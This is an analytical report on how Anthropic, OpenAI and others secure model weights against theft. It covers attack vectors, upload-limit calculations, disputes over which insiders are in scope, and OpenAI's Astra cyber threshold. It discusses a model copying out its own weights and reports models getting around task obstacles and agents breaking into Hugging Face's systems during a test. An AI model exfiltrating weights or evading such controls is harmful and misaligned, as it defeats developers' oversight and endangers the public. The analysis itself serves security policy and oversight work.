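| Third-party environments | Document how models on partners' computers will meet the other criteria | An activity (documentation), about outcomes elsewhere |

The only complete outcome is keeping the weights from being stolen. A company could carry out everything in the table and still have its weights stolen through one forgotten copy. In principle, a company with unusual but excellent defences could also be hard to steal from while following few of the usual standards.

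The matching criteria for the deployment standard are stricter in one respect, because they require test attacks to *demonstrate* that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the product. The security criteria require Anthropic to plan attacks by expert testers, but they do not specify what the testers must fail to do. Anthropic could easily have added such a requirement, for example that a well-funded team be unable to copy the weights within three months. Passing this test would not have proved that the weights were secure, since real criminals may be luckier or more patient than the testers, but it would have tied the words "highly protected" to an observable result.

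In October 2024, Anthropic revised the policy, replacing detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards. It described the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". There was a good reason for the change, since a control that makes sense one year may be obsolete the next. But the revision removed items that an outsider could have checked and didn't add a measurable outcome to replace them, so Anthropic's own judgment of its security carries more weight under the newer version.

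### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic sorted the ways of stealing its weights into six attack vectors. Four are ways to get in: compromising an employee's laptop or phone, tampering with software or services the company depends on, breaking into an office or coercing staff, and attacking the company's cloud systems. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more, and the sixth is exfiltration, or getting the data out. Anthropic asked outside partners to check the analysis and ran simulated attacks to look for controls it had overlooked.

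This list is much coarser than RAND's 38 vectors, and the published version has at least one gap. It mentions coercing employees but not bribing them, although RAND gave criminal groups a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding with bribes. A fuller internal version may well cover bribery.

The activation report counts more than 100 new controls and describes four in some detail. Suppose a criminal group emails an engineer a file containing malware. Anthropic's computers use allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, so the file should do nothing. Anthropic claims only that this control, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". RAND thought groups of this class had a good chance of finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, so the later defences matter.

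If the group takes over the engineer's account, it would still face the two-party control that Anthropic had planned in 2024. It would also need the engineer's hardware key and would have to deceive or recruit a second employee to approve the request.

The group might instead try to insert malicious code into Anthropic's own software. The company requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security systems. Each change must also carry a cryptographic signature, and critical parts of the code have designated owners. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks don't slow engineers down too much. The last of the four controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so even a group that reached the weights would need time to extract them.

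Many of the other measures are standard practice, including encryption, central logging, automated alerts and decoys. Much of what Anthropic reported in May 2025 matches the plans it had published in October 2024, including allowlisting and vetted hardware suppliers. The plans did not include the limit on outbound data, which Anthropic called its most distinctive control. The May 2025 account omits other items that were in the plans, including an executive council to oversee security and regular sweeps of the offices for hidden listening devices. Anthropic may not have dropped them, because the account covers only a selection of its controls.

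The share of employees working on security is one of the few numbers in the published case, and it can be compared directly with the policy. Anthropic anticipated in the standard that roughly 5 to 10% of employees would need to work on security or related tasks, and it later reported 5.2%. The company said that this fulfilled its commitment, which is true, but only just. The figure is also a poor measure of protection, because it would fall if Anthropic hired a large sales team without changing its defences, and rise if the company counted more jobs as "security-adjacent". It does at least show that more than a handful of people worked on security.

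### How a limit on outbound data buys time

The weights are so large that a company can protect them partly by limiting how much data leaves the building, as RAND proposed for SL4. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early statement of the idea from the AI safety group Redwood Research, pointed out that such a limit could work even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers running the model.

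The time needed to copy a model out is

t = 8S ÷ r

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, r is the limit in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. Anthropic has not published S or r for Opus 4, so the following figures are purely illustrative. A model of 2 terabytes contains 8 × 2 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy out 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | about 4.4 hours |
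| 100 megabits per second | about 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | about 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | about 185 days |

Whether 44 hours is a long time depends on how quickly the company would notice. If D is the time it takes to detect a theft and stop it, the limit protects the model only if copying takes longer than that:

t > D, so r < 8S ÷ D

For the same 2-terabyte model, a company that can stop a theft within a day can allow up to about 185 megabits per second. If it needs a week, the limit is about 26, and if it needs 30 days, about 6. These limits leave no margin for error. D includes the time to respond as well as the time to raise the alarm. A theft that starts on Friday evening at 100 megabits per second finishes before Monday morning, so an alert that sits in someone's inbox over the weekend comes too late to stop it.

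The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the site. If each server may send 1 megabit per second and an intruder controls a hundred of them, the transfer would take 44 hours instead of 185 days.

The limit must also be high enough to let customers' answers through, as RAND's SL4 example showed. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a limit alone would delay theft by about one day. A terabyte a day is roughly 93 megabits per second, close to the second row of the table. A commenter on their post estimated that a single data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes a day. At 10 terabytes a day, the 2-terabyte model could be stolen in under five hours.

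Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing the answers before they leave. Language models predict text well, and predictable text takes little space to encode. In their tests on two large collections of real chatbot conversations, specialised versions of a small model compressed responses to about 9% of their original size. If that worked for all traffic, the company could cut its limit to about a tenth, and stealing the 2-terabyte model would take about 20 days.

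Thieves can use compression as well. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 3 terabytes if each parameter is stored in eight bits, but only 1.5 terabytes if four bits are enough. A thief may also accept a copy that is slow to unpack or slightly worse than the original. If someone could shrink the files sixteenfold, the 185 days in the last row of the table would become less than 12. The relevant S is therefore the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which is harder to know than the size of the company's own file.

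However, a thief will rarely be able to use the full limit. Customers would notice if the service stopped answering for two days, so the thief has to fit the stolen data into spare capacity or hide it inside real answers. Redwood Research thought it would be difficult to hide much data in answers without making them visibly worse. It also suggested regularly reordering the weights in a way that does not change the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen in different weeks would not fit together. The post's writer, who disclaimed expertise in security, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the data centre physically, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

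Even a perfect limit would not stop every attack. Someone could carry the weights out on a storage device, or copy them from another site that has no limit. An intruder who controls the servers could also run the model there without safeguards. That is less serious than theft, because the company can still shut the intruder out.

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) presented Anthropic's own limits as a way "to prevent anyone from stealing the entire model weights", but in May 2025 Anthropic called them preliminary. It expected that "over time" they would make it very difficult to copy out the weights undetected, which implies that they did not yet do so at launch. Anthropic could already report an indirect benefit, because setting any limit required staff to find out what data was leaving their systems and why, and this made unusual traffic easier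 to spot. That should shorten D, so the work may have been worthwhile even while r was still too high.

### Weights on other companies' computers

The activation report covers the fourth criterion, third-party environments, in one table entry. Partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including multifactor login, code review by several people, audit logs, protections against insiders, and approval before anyone deploys a model. The entry doesn't say whether anyone has checked that partners comply. It also doesn't mention limits on outbound data, Anthropic's most distinctive control. Since the list is not exhaustive, it is unclear whether those limits apply to copies of the model in partners' environments.

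In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, publicly challenged this part of the case in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Habryka argued that a developer's weight security is at most as good as that of the companies whose machines it uses, and noted that the standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and would all gain from a rival's best model. If a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, Habryka argued, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought this was unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year, but objected that Anthropic had promised protection it probably could not deliver.

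Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions, though he could not discuss particular partners. A second Anthropic employee argued that the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders covered the scenario anyway, but Habryka disputed that reading. The employee also argued that the main danger from a model like Opus 4 is that it might help an individual or a small group of terrorists, and that theft by a large American technology company would do little to increase that danger.

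The point about risk is a good reason not to worry much about this scenario for Opus 4, but it does not show that Anthropic met its standard, which lists corporate espionage teams without exempting the largest ones. Neither side could prove its position on the technical question. Physical access is a serious threat in principle, but whether a cloud company's staff could extract the weights depends on arrangements that Anthropic and its partners keep confidential.

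### How far the published case goes

The published evidence shows that Anthropic did substantial work. It named the attackers it was defending against, analysed how they might proceed and described specific controls. Independent auditors have also certified parts of its security programme under general standards, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These audits check that a company has suitable controls and follows them, but they do not test whether an organised crime group could steal a model's weights.

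Readers have only Anthropic's word that the controls work against the attackers in scope. Anthropic reported simulated attacks and penetration tests but published no results, so outsiders don't know whether the testers reached the weights or how long they went undetected. The time to detection would have given a rough value for D. Anthropic also wrote that outside auditors had examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not name the auditors or publish their suggestions. A design audit can find missing controls, but it can't show whether staff use the existing ones.

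The activation report also makes a stronger claim about deployment than about security. Anthropic says it believes its deployment measures make it robust to persistent misuse, and it refers readers to a separate report on why they are sufficient. The security section contains no similar statement that the company is now "highly protected", and has no separate report. It has a table listing measures beside each criterion. This supports the conclusion that Anthropic carried out the required activities, but readers have to infer whether the company is highly protected as a result.

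Anthropic has good reason to withhold some details, since publishing a list of its weak points would help thieves, and its policy requires only public summaries. The full Safeguards Report went to the people who approved the launch, and it may contain much better evidence. But Anthropic could still publish facts that would be of little use to a thief, such as the scope of its audits or the share of known problems it fixes on time.

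Anthropic acknowledged that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and its list of planned improvements begins with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Any large company has some exceptions, and most are probably harmless. Letting a designer install an unapproved drawing program matters little if that laptop cannot reach the weights. But an exception that let a maintenance account read the weights without a second person's approval would defeat two-party control, however many other controls were in place. Anthropic did not publish how many exceptions remained when it launched Opus 4, or whether any applied to the systems that held the weights.

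## Which attackers may a security standard leave out?

A thief can exploit gaps in a company's controls or in its security standard, which may not cover every attacker. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard excludes several groups of attackers, and the company added to these exclusions eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4.

### Why the list matters

A company's defences might stop a criminal gang but not one of its own engineers. If its list of attackers includes engineers, its claim that its security is sufficient is false. The company could make the claim true by removing engineers from the list, but the weights would be just as easy to steal.

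If p is again the chance of theft and R the harm that follows, the risk from theft is a sum over every possible attacker a:

risk from theft ≈ Σ pₐ × Rₐ

The sum still includes any attacker that the standard leaves out, so the company needs some other reason to think that attacker's term is small, such as evidence that the attacker is unlikely to succeed or could do little extra harm with the model. Rₐ also has to include any harm that follows the theft, whoever causes it. An employee who steals the weights for money may not want to hurt anyone, but the buyer might, and once the weights are online, it hardly matters who took them because anyone can use them.

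### Who is in scope and who is not

The table compares the ASL-3 list, as it has stood since 14 May 2025, with OC3, RAND's term for the attackers that its SL3 should stop.

| Attacker | ASL-3 Security Standard | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised cybercrime group | In scope | In scope |
| Hacktivists, terrorists or corporate spies | In scope | In scope up to OC3 resources (about ten professionals and $1 million) |
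| State programme using broad, untargeted attacks | In scope | In scope up to OC3 resources |
| Employee who cannot get access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Employee who has that access or can request it | Out of scope | In scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing and novel zero-day attacks | Out of scope | Out of scope above OC3 resources |
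| State programme that specifically targets the company | Out of scope | Out of scope above OC3 resources |

The main difference is that SL3 covers employees with access to the weights, and the ASL-3 standard does not. Anthropic calls these employees "sophisticated insiders", but the term refers to their access, not their skill, so it includes a careless researcher who can request the weights and excludes a brilliant hacker in the accounts department, who counts as a basic insider. A company can therefore meet the ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

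In another respect, Anthropic promises more than SL3 requires. A spying operation with a budget of $10 million is beyond OC3, but Anthropic lists "corporate espionage teams" with no limit on size or budget. This later caused trouble when critics asked about some of the world's largest companies.

Short descriptions of the standard tend to omit these exceptions. In its launch post, Anthropic called the ASL-3 protections "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers", and the policy's opening summary also refers to non-state attackers in general. But an employee who sells the weights is also a non-state attacker, and the standard doesn't cover that employee if they have access.

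Anthropic excludes targeted state attacks and the ten or so strongest non-state groups on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". A model that helps undergraduates adds little for a state that already has expert weapons scientists. The argument is reasonable but limited, because the follow-up tests measure the model only against thresholds for weapons and AI research. In the same policy, Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks as an ability that might need stronger safeguards, but set no threshold for it. A stolen model could therefore help a state's hackers in ways that the required tests did not measure against any threshold.

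The same reason does not justify excluding employees. An employee with a basic science degree and a grievance is the kind of person Anthropic's bioweapons threshold describes, so the company needed a separate argument to exclude insiders.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Anthropic committed in version 2.1 of its policy to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The main text still lists "internal employees" as in scope, and the exclusion is in a footnote.

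Suppose three employees each want to steal a model's weights. An accountant with no authorized way to reach the weights tries to hack into the systems that hold them. A researcher who can request access plans to sell a copy to a gang. A second researcher, who has the same access, works for a foreign intelligence service. The old wording covered the accountant and, on its most natural reading, the first researcher. The new wording covers only the accountant, who would have to break in much as an outsider would.

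Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its log of updates. The new footnote is more precise than the old one, which never defined "most insider risk", but it doesn't define what counts as a system that processes weights. Anthropic also has not said how many employees have access to such a system. The change is fairly small if only a few dozen do, but if most of the technical staff do, the standard no longer covers most of the people who could steal the weights without breaking in.

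Anthropic still has some defences against these insiders, even though the standard leaves them out. The two-party control it reported at the launch of Opus 4 guards against a lone employee with access, and the footnote commits the company to strengthening such protections as it prepares for higher levels. But Anthropic no longer has to show that these defences are good enough.

### Anthropic's reasons

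The changelog attached to version 2.2 gives a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that require the standard.

For bioweapons, Anthropic argues that the danger comes from "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It thinks a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft. It adds that the relatively few employees capable of theft do not significantly affect the risk.

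This argument works for an employee who keeps the stolen model or passes it to one careful buyer, but not for one who posts the weights online. A single leak would give large numbers of people an unguarded model, which is what Anthropic fears, and the company can't recall a leaked file the way it can repair a jailbreak. Having few potential thieves keeps pₐ low but doesn't reduce Rₐ. The comparison with jailbreaks also weakens as the company gets better at blocking them, since theft then accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

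Anthropic argues that, at the threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work, the main threats generally do not depend on theft and instead involve AI systems sabotaging the company's work from within. But Anthropic also requires the ASL-3 Security Standard at this threshold, and that standard is for preventing theft. If theft hardly matters there, the argument seems to count against requiring the standard at all, not just against covering insiders. Security controls may also make sabotage harder, but then an employee who could get around them would still be a concern.

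This second reason mattered little for Opus 4, which came under the standard because of the bioweapons threshold. It became more relevant as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to establish with confidence.

### Criticism of the timing and the substance

The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which had proposed limits on outbound data.

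Greenblatt suspected that when Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 security, the measures it had ready met the new standard but not the old one. Otherwise, he reasoned, the company would have had little reason to change the standard. If he was right, Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy until 14 May.

Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. The company may have found a problem in a late security review and contained it until the policy changed. Or it may have decided only after the change that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, although that would have left at most eight days before the launch.

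The timing is a good reason to ask whether there was a breach, but it does not prove one. The dates missing from Anthropic's account of the launch would probably settle this. The word "quietly" is a little harsh, because Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the change and explained it in the changelog. Greenblatt credited the company for its page of updates and thought other developers had weaker security commitments.

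Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to the view that theft matters little at the bioweapons threshold, but worried that people will steal valuable models for other reasons, and that copies will then spread while users get better at drawing out dangerous abilities. Still, Greenblatt did not think a temporary lapse in Opus 4's security would matter very much.

Greenblatt objected more strongly to the argument about AI research. A model that can replace junior researchers could speed up the work of a less careful developer that stole it. The ASL-3 standard also has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, which for AI research is very high. Anthropic defines that threshold as achieving in one year what would take two years at the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. The company roughly estimates that this is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt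 thought the lower research threshold should probably trigger ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by states.

This criticism is valid. In its published reasoning, Anthropic considered what a model might do inside the company but said little about what a rival might do with a stolen copy. How much this omission matters depends on how much a rival would gain, which is hard to estimate. A rival with a similar model would gain less than one two years behind.

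### Can a company stop gangs but not insiders?

Greenblatt also objects that a company that cannot stop an employee with access from stealing the weights may not be able to stop criminal groups, which remain in scope. These groups often break in by taking over an employee's account.

Suppose a gang takes over a researcher's laptop. If the researcher has permanent access to the weights, the gang now has it too, and the company has failed to stop an attacker the standard covers. Under two-party control, the gang would find it harder to get the weights than the researcher would, because the researcher can press the physical key and give a colleague a convincing reason for the request.

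In practice, the insider exclusion doesn't let Anthropic skip most of the relevant controls, because it also needs them against gangs. The exclusion matters mainly for thefts that depend on an employee being physically present or trusted by colleagues.

Greenblatt pointed out a less obvious drawback of the new wording. Employees who understand security can judge a company's defences by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. When the standard covered most insiders, an employee who found an easy way to steal them had evidence that the company was falling short. Now the same discovery may not show that the company is violating the standard, so staff are in a weaker position to complain.

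### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

The dispute that Habryka began over Claude's cloud hosts was largely about who counts as an "insider". A thief employed by Amazon, Google or Microsoft might count as a corporate spy, whom the standard covers, or as a sophisticated insider, whom it excludes.

Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Under a broader definition, Habryka argued, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executive of any rival, in return for a promise not to use them, and still meet its standard. The policy's separate criterion for third-party environments also supports this reading. Habryka also did not think that the cloud companies belonged among the ten or so exempt non-state groups. Their staff with physical access would not need a novel zero-day attack, and a list that included Amazon and Google would probably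 have more than ten names.

Anthropic's Jason Clinton publicly denied that the company had made any exceptions for cloud environments. Clinton later wrote privately, according to Habryka, that the May change to the policy dealt with the concern. The two answers are compatible only because the ASL-3 standard has its own exclusions.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, thought the insider exclusion covered Habryka's scenario. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. Such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and a company already has selfish motives to keep the group small and vetted. Another reader searched RAND's 2024 study for the word "insider". Almost every passage mentioned only employees, but one gave company employees as an example of insiders,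 which leaves room for others.

Habryka had asked somewhere between 5 and 15 people about the wording, and put the chance that a neutral judge would reject Karnofsky's reading at about 75%. Habryka also estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. To see why that matters, suppose purely for illustration that each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is

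1 − 0.9999⁷⁵ ≈ 0.7% for 75 people, and 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22% for 2,500.

Anthropic's argument that few employees could steal the weights is much weaker if thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to them. Karnofsky doubted that they did.

That reply exposed a second ambiguity. The footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access to *systems that process* weights, but Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the *weights themselves*. He had asked colleagues and still did not know why the footnote used the broader wording.

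The choice of reading determines how a standard treats a technician who can walk up to a machine running Claude but has no permission to read the weights. The table shows what each reading implies for the technician and three other people.

| Person | Insiders are only Anthropic's own staff | Insiders include partners' staff with access to the systems | Insiders include partners' staff with authorised access to the weights |
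|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud technician with physical access only | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| Cloud engineer with authorised access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud executive who orders a theft | In scope | Out of scope if the executive can get access to the systems | In scope unless the executive has authorised access |
| Anthropic researcher with authorised access | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

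If the technician steals the weights, Anthropic has failed to stop an attacker it promised to guard against, except under the second reading. The harm is the same under all three. None of the readings settles the case where a gang bribes the technician, because the gang is in scope even when the technician is not.

Karnofsky's clarification therefore brought the argument back to a technical question: whether Anthropic is highly protected against someone standing next to the machine, as it has to be if the technician is in scope. Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System as an example of how this is possible. Amazon designed it so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. Anthropic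 had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist these attackers, which Habryka took as a sign that data centres could not yet do so.

In his last reply, Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against the groups in scope, including partners' employees with physical access but no authorisation. He added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought such strong protection unlikely when the exchange ended.

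Habryka seems right about the wording. A reader who sees "corporate espionage teams" on a list of covered attackers would not expect a footnote about insiders to exclude the companies best placed to steal model weights. But nothing either side published shows whether Anthropic met the standard. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settles unintended ambiguities, so Anthropic could choose the interpretation outsiders would judge it by. It also committed to trying to clarify such ambiguities in the next update.

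Habryka suggested naming the large cloud companies as an exception, or at least defining "insider" clearly. Karnofsky agreed to push for a clarification or revision. He also concluded that such detailed commitments were probably a mistake, because developers cannot know in advance which protections will matter most.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it recommends that developers whose models cross the bioweapons threshold take precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to what Karnofsky had said was needed. For models that can automate the work of whole research teams, it recommends protection even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. It also suggests that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. That would be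 a clearer way to exempt a cloud partner than calling its staff insiders, but no such regime exists yet.

### The model as a possible thief

Every attacker on the ASL-3 list is a person or a group of people. The first Responsible Scaling Policy also covered the risk that a model might escape during internal use. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an analysis of the October 2024 version, pointed out that the new policy dealt only with security and did not mention self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights. The analysis added that the old policy had not really required protection against this at ASL-3 either.

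The subject returned in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report from April on Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to a small group of customers. One of the report's six routes to serious harm is that the model copies itself out and operates independently. The report breaks the risk into two parts:

risk ≈ (chance that the model tries) × (chance that the attempt succeeds)

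Tests of the model's behaviour help estimate the first part. Monitoring and security, including weight security, reduce the second. Anthropic judged the overall risk across all six routes to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It did not believe the model had dangerous, consistent goals of its own, though the model sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles in its tasks.

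Anthropic used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic said it could not rely on the model's limited access to rule out any of the six routes. The model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity also made it better at getting around restrictions.

In some ways, such a model is more like an employee with access than a gang. It is already inside the network, and colleagues expect it to run commands and change code. A model cannot carry a disk out of the building, so a limit on outbound data may work better against it than against a person. Two-party control may work less well if another copy of the same model helps review the request, because the two copies could share a flaw.

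By July 2026, Anthropic was planning to monitor its AI development for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". If it had used "insider" that way in May 2025, a model with access to systems that process weights would have been a sophisticated insider, so the ASL-3 standard would not have covered it. Self-exfiltration also blurs Anthropic's 2025 distinction between theft and sabotage by an AI system, because the system itself would be stealing the weights.

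Anthropic reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed a significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

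## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers tie security to launches?

Anthropic published its list of attackers, so critics could dispute it. OpenAI instead publishes a list of security practices. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels but only recommends them.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The newest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (15 April 2025), sets two thresholds for each of the three kinds of dangerous ability that OpenAI tracks. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

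| Ability | High threshold | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningfully helps novices to create known threats | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for external release, and safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
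| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |

Security controls are a requirement for all three abilities and the only requirement for self-improvement. That makes sense if the main danger of a model that speeds up AI research is that someone else might get it.

When any ability reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework does not contain such a standard.

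OpenAI requires security controls for High-capability models "as they are developed", whereas safeguards against misuse can wait until release. But it does most of its required capability testing before a deployment, so it may not know during training that a model has become dangerous enough to need the controls. For example, if a model crossed the biological threshold in March and OpenAI tested it in June for a July launch, a thief could steal the weights in April, before anyone had classified the model as High-capability.

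OpenAI partly addresses this problem in two ways. It starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it can choose to test a version partway through training if its forecasts justify that. It could also avoid the problem by applying the controls to every model it trains. Many of the listed controls seem to work this way already. For example, strict limits on access apply to all models.

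### What the controls are

OpenAI groups the required practices under six headings:

- **Threat modelling:** staff map the ways that external and internal attackers might reach a model, and keep the analysis up to date.
- **Layered defence:** the company combines physical security, separated networks, isolated workloads and encryption.
- **Access:** employees get only the access their jobs need, use multifactor login and managed devices, and "may" need additional approvals.
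- **Software and suppliers:** engineers review and test code, several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, and the company vets its suppliers.
- **Operations:** staff monitor logs around the clock, fix known flaws and run simulated attacks.
- **Auditing:** outside auditors check the controls regularly, and OpenAI publishes summaries of the findings.

The controls should also align with established general standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53.

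OpenAI's written scope is wider than Anthropic's because it covers internal attackers without excluding employees who have access to the weights. But OpenAI doesn't specify how capable an attacker its controls should stop, so a company could follow every item on its list at either RAND's SL2 or SL4. The list also lacks two of the more specific measures that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, a limit on outbound data and a requirement that a second person authorize access. OpenAI says only that access may need further approvals.

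It is unclear whether the whole list is compulsory. OpenAI introduces it with "We will require the following practices", but the list sits in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards that OpenAI warns readers not to treat as definitive. The "We will require" sentence is specifically about security, so it probably prevails, though OpenAI could defend either reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of version 2, objects that outsiders cannot evaluate OpenAI's level of security from principles this general, which seems right.

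OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and keep them more protective than the other developer's.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

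### What OpenAI reported about its first High models

OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In the system card, OpenAI said it protected its weights with access control, hardened infrastructure, controls on outbound traffic, monitoring, and programmes for detecting intruders and insider threats. Its framework doesn't require the controls on outbound traffic. OpenAI didn't say how much data those controls allowed out, name a class of attacker or report any results from attempts to steal the weights.

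This shows which kinds of defence OpenAI used, but not whether they were enough. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, two months earlier, also didn't show whether its defences were enough, but it gave considerably more detail, including a table that matched measures to criteria.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By August, the company had a model that might have crossed the next threshold.

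### Astra and the Critical standard

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

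OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It was already tightening its security because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

OpenAI introduced stricter controls for its most capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It paused any internal work on its Astra model that did not yet meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

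eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* added later in August that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement.

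OpenAI stopped activities that presumably mattered to it commercially, partly because of concerns about weight security, which is good evidence that its thresholds can delay work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that workloads stayed paused until they complied with the new safeguards, which included encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

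It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. If those controls were the Critical standard, OpenAI kept to the rule, because each activity could resume once it complied. But the company did not publish them as a standard or explain what kind of attacker they were meant to stop. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. No new version seems to have appeared before the launch.

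A larger gap in the argument for release is that OpenAI left theft of the weights out of its discussion of severe cyber harm in *Path to Astra*. It considered only that malicious people might use the model, or that the model might take harmful actions without authorisation. Its defences against malicious people were refusals, screening software, tighter rules for risky accounts and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, none of which would hold back a thief with the weights for long.

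In the earlier formula's terms, OpenAI argued in detail that R(product) was low but said much less about p, the chance of theft. R(stolen) is unusually high for Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

A thief might need to take those steps to reach a company's weights. A gang with a stolen copy of Astra could attempt operations that RAND expected only from better-resourced attackers, including attacks on AI companies. A leak of one such model could therefore raise p for the next.

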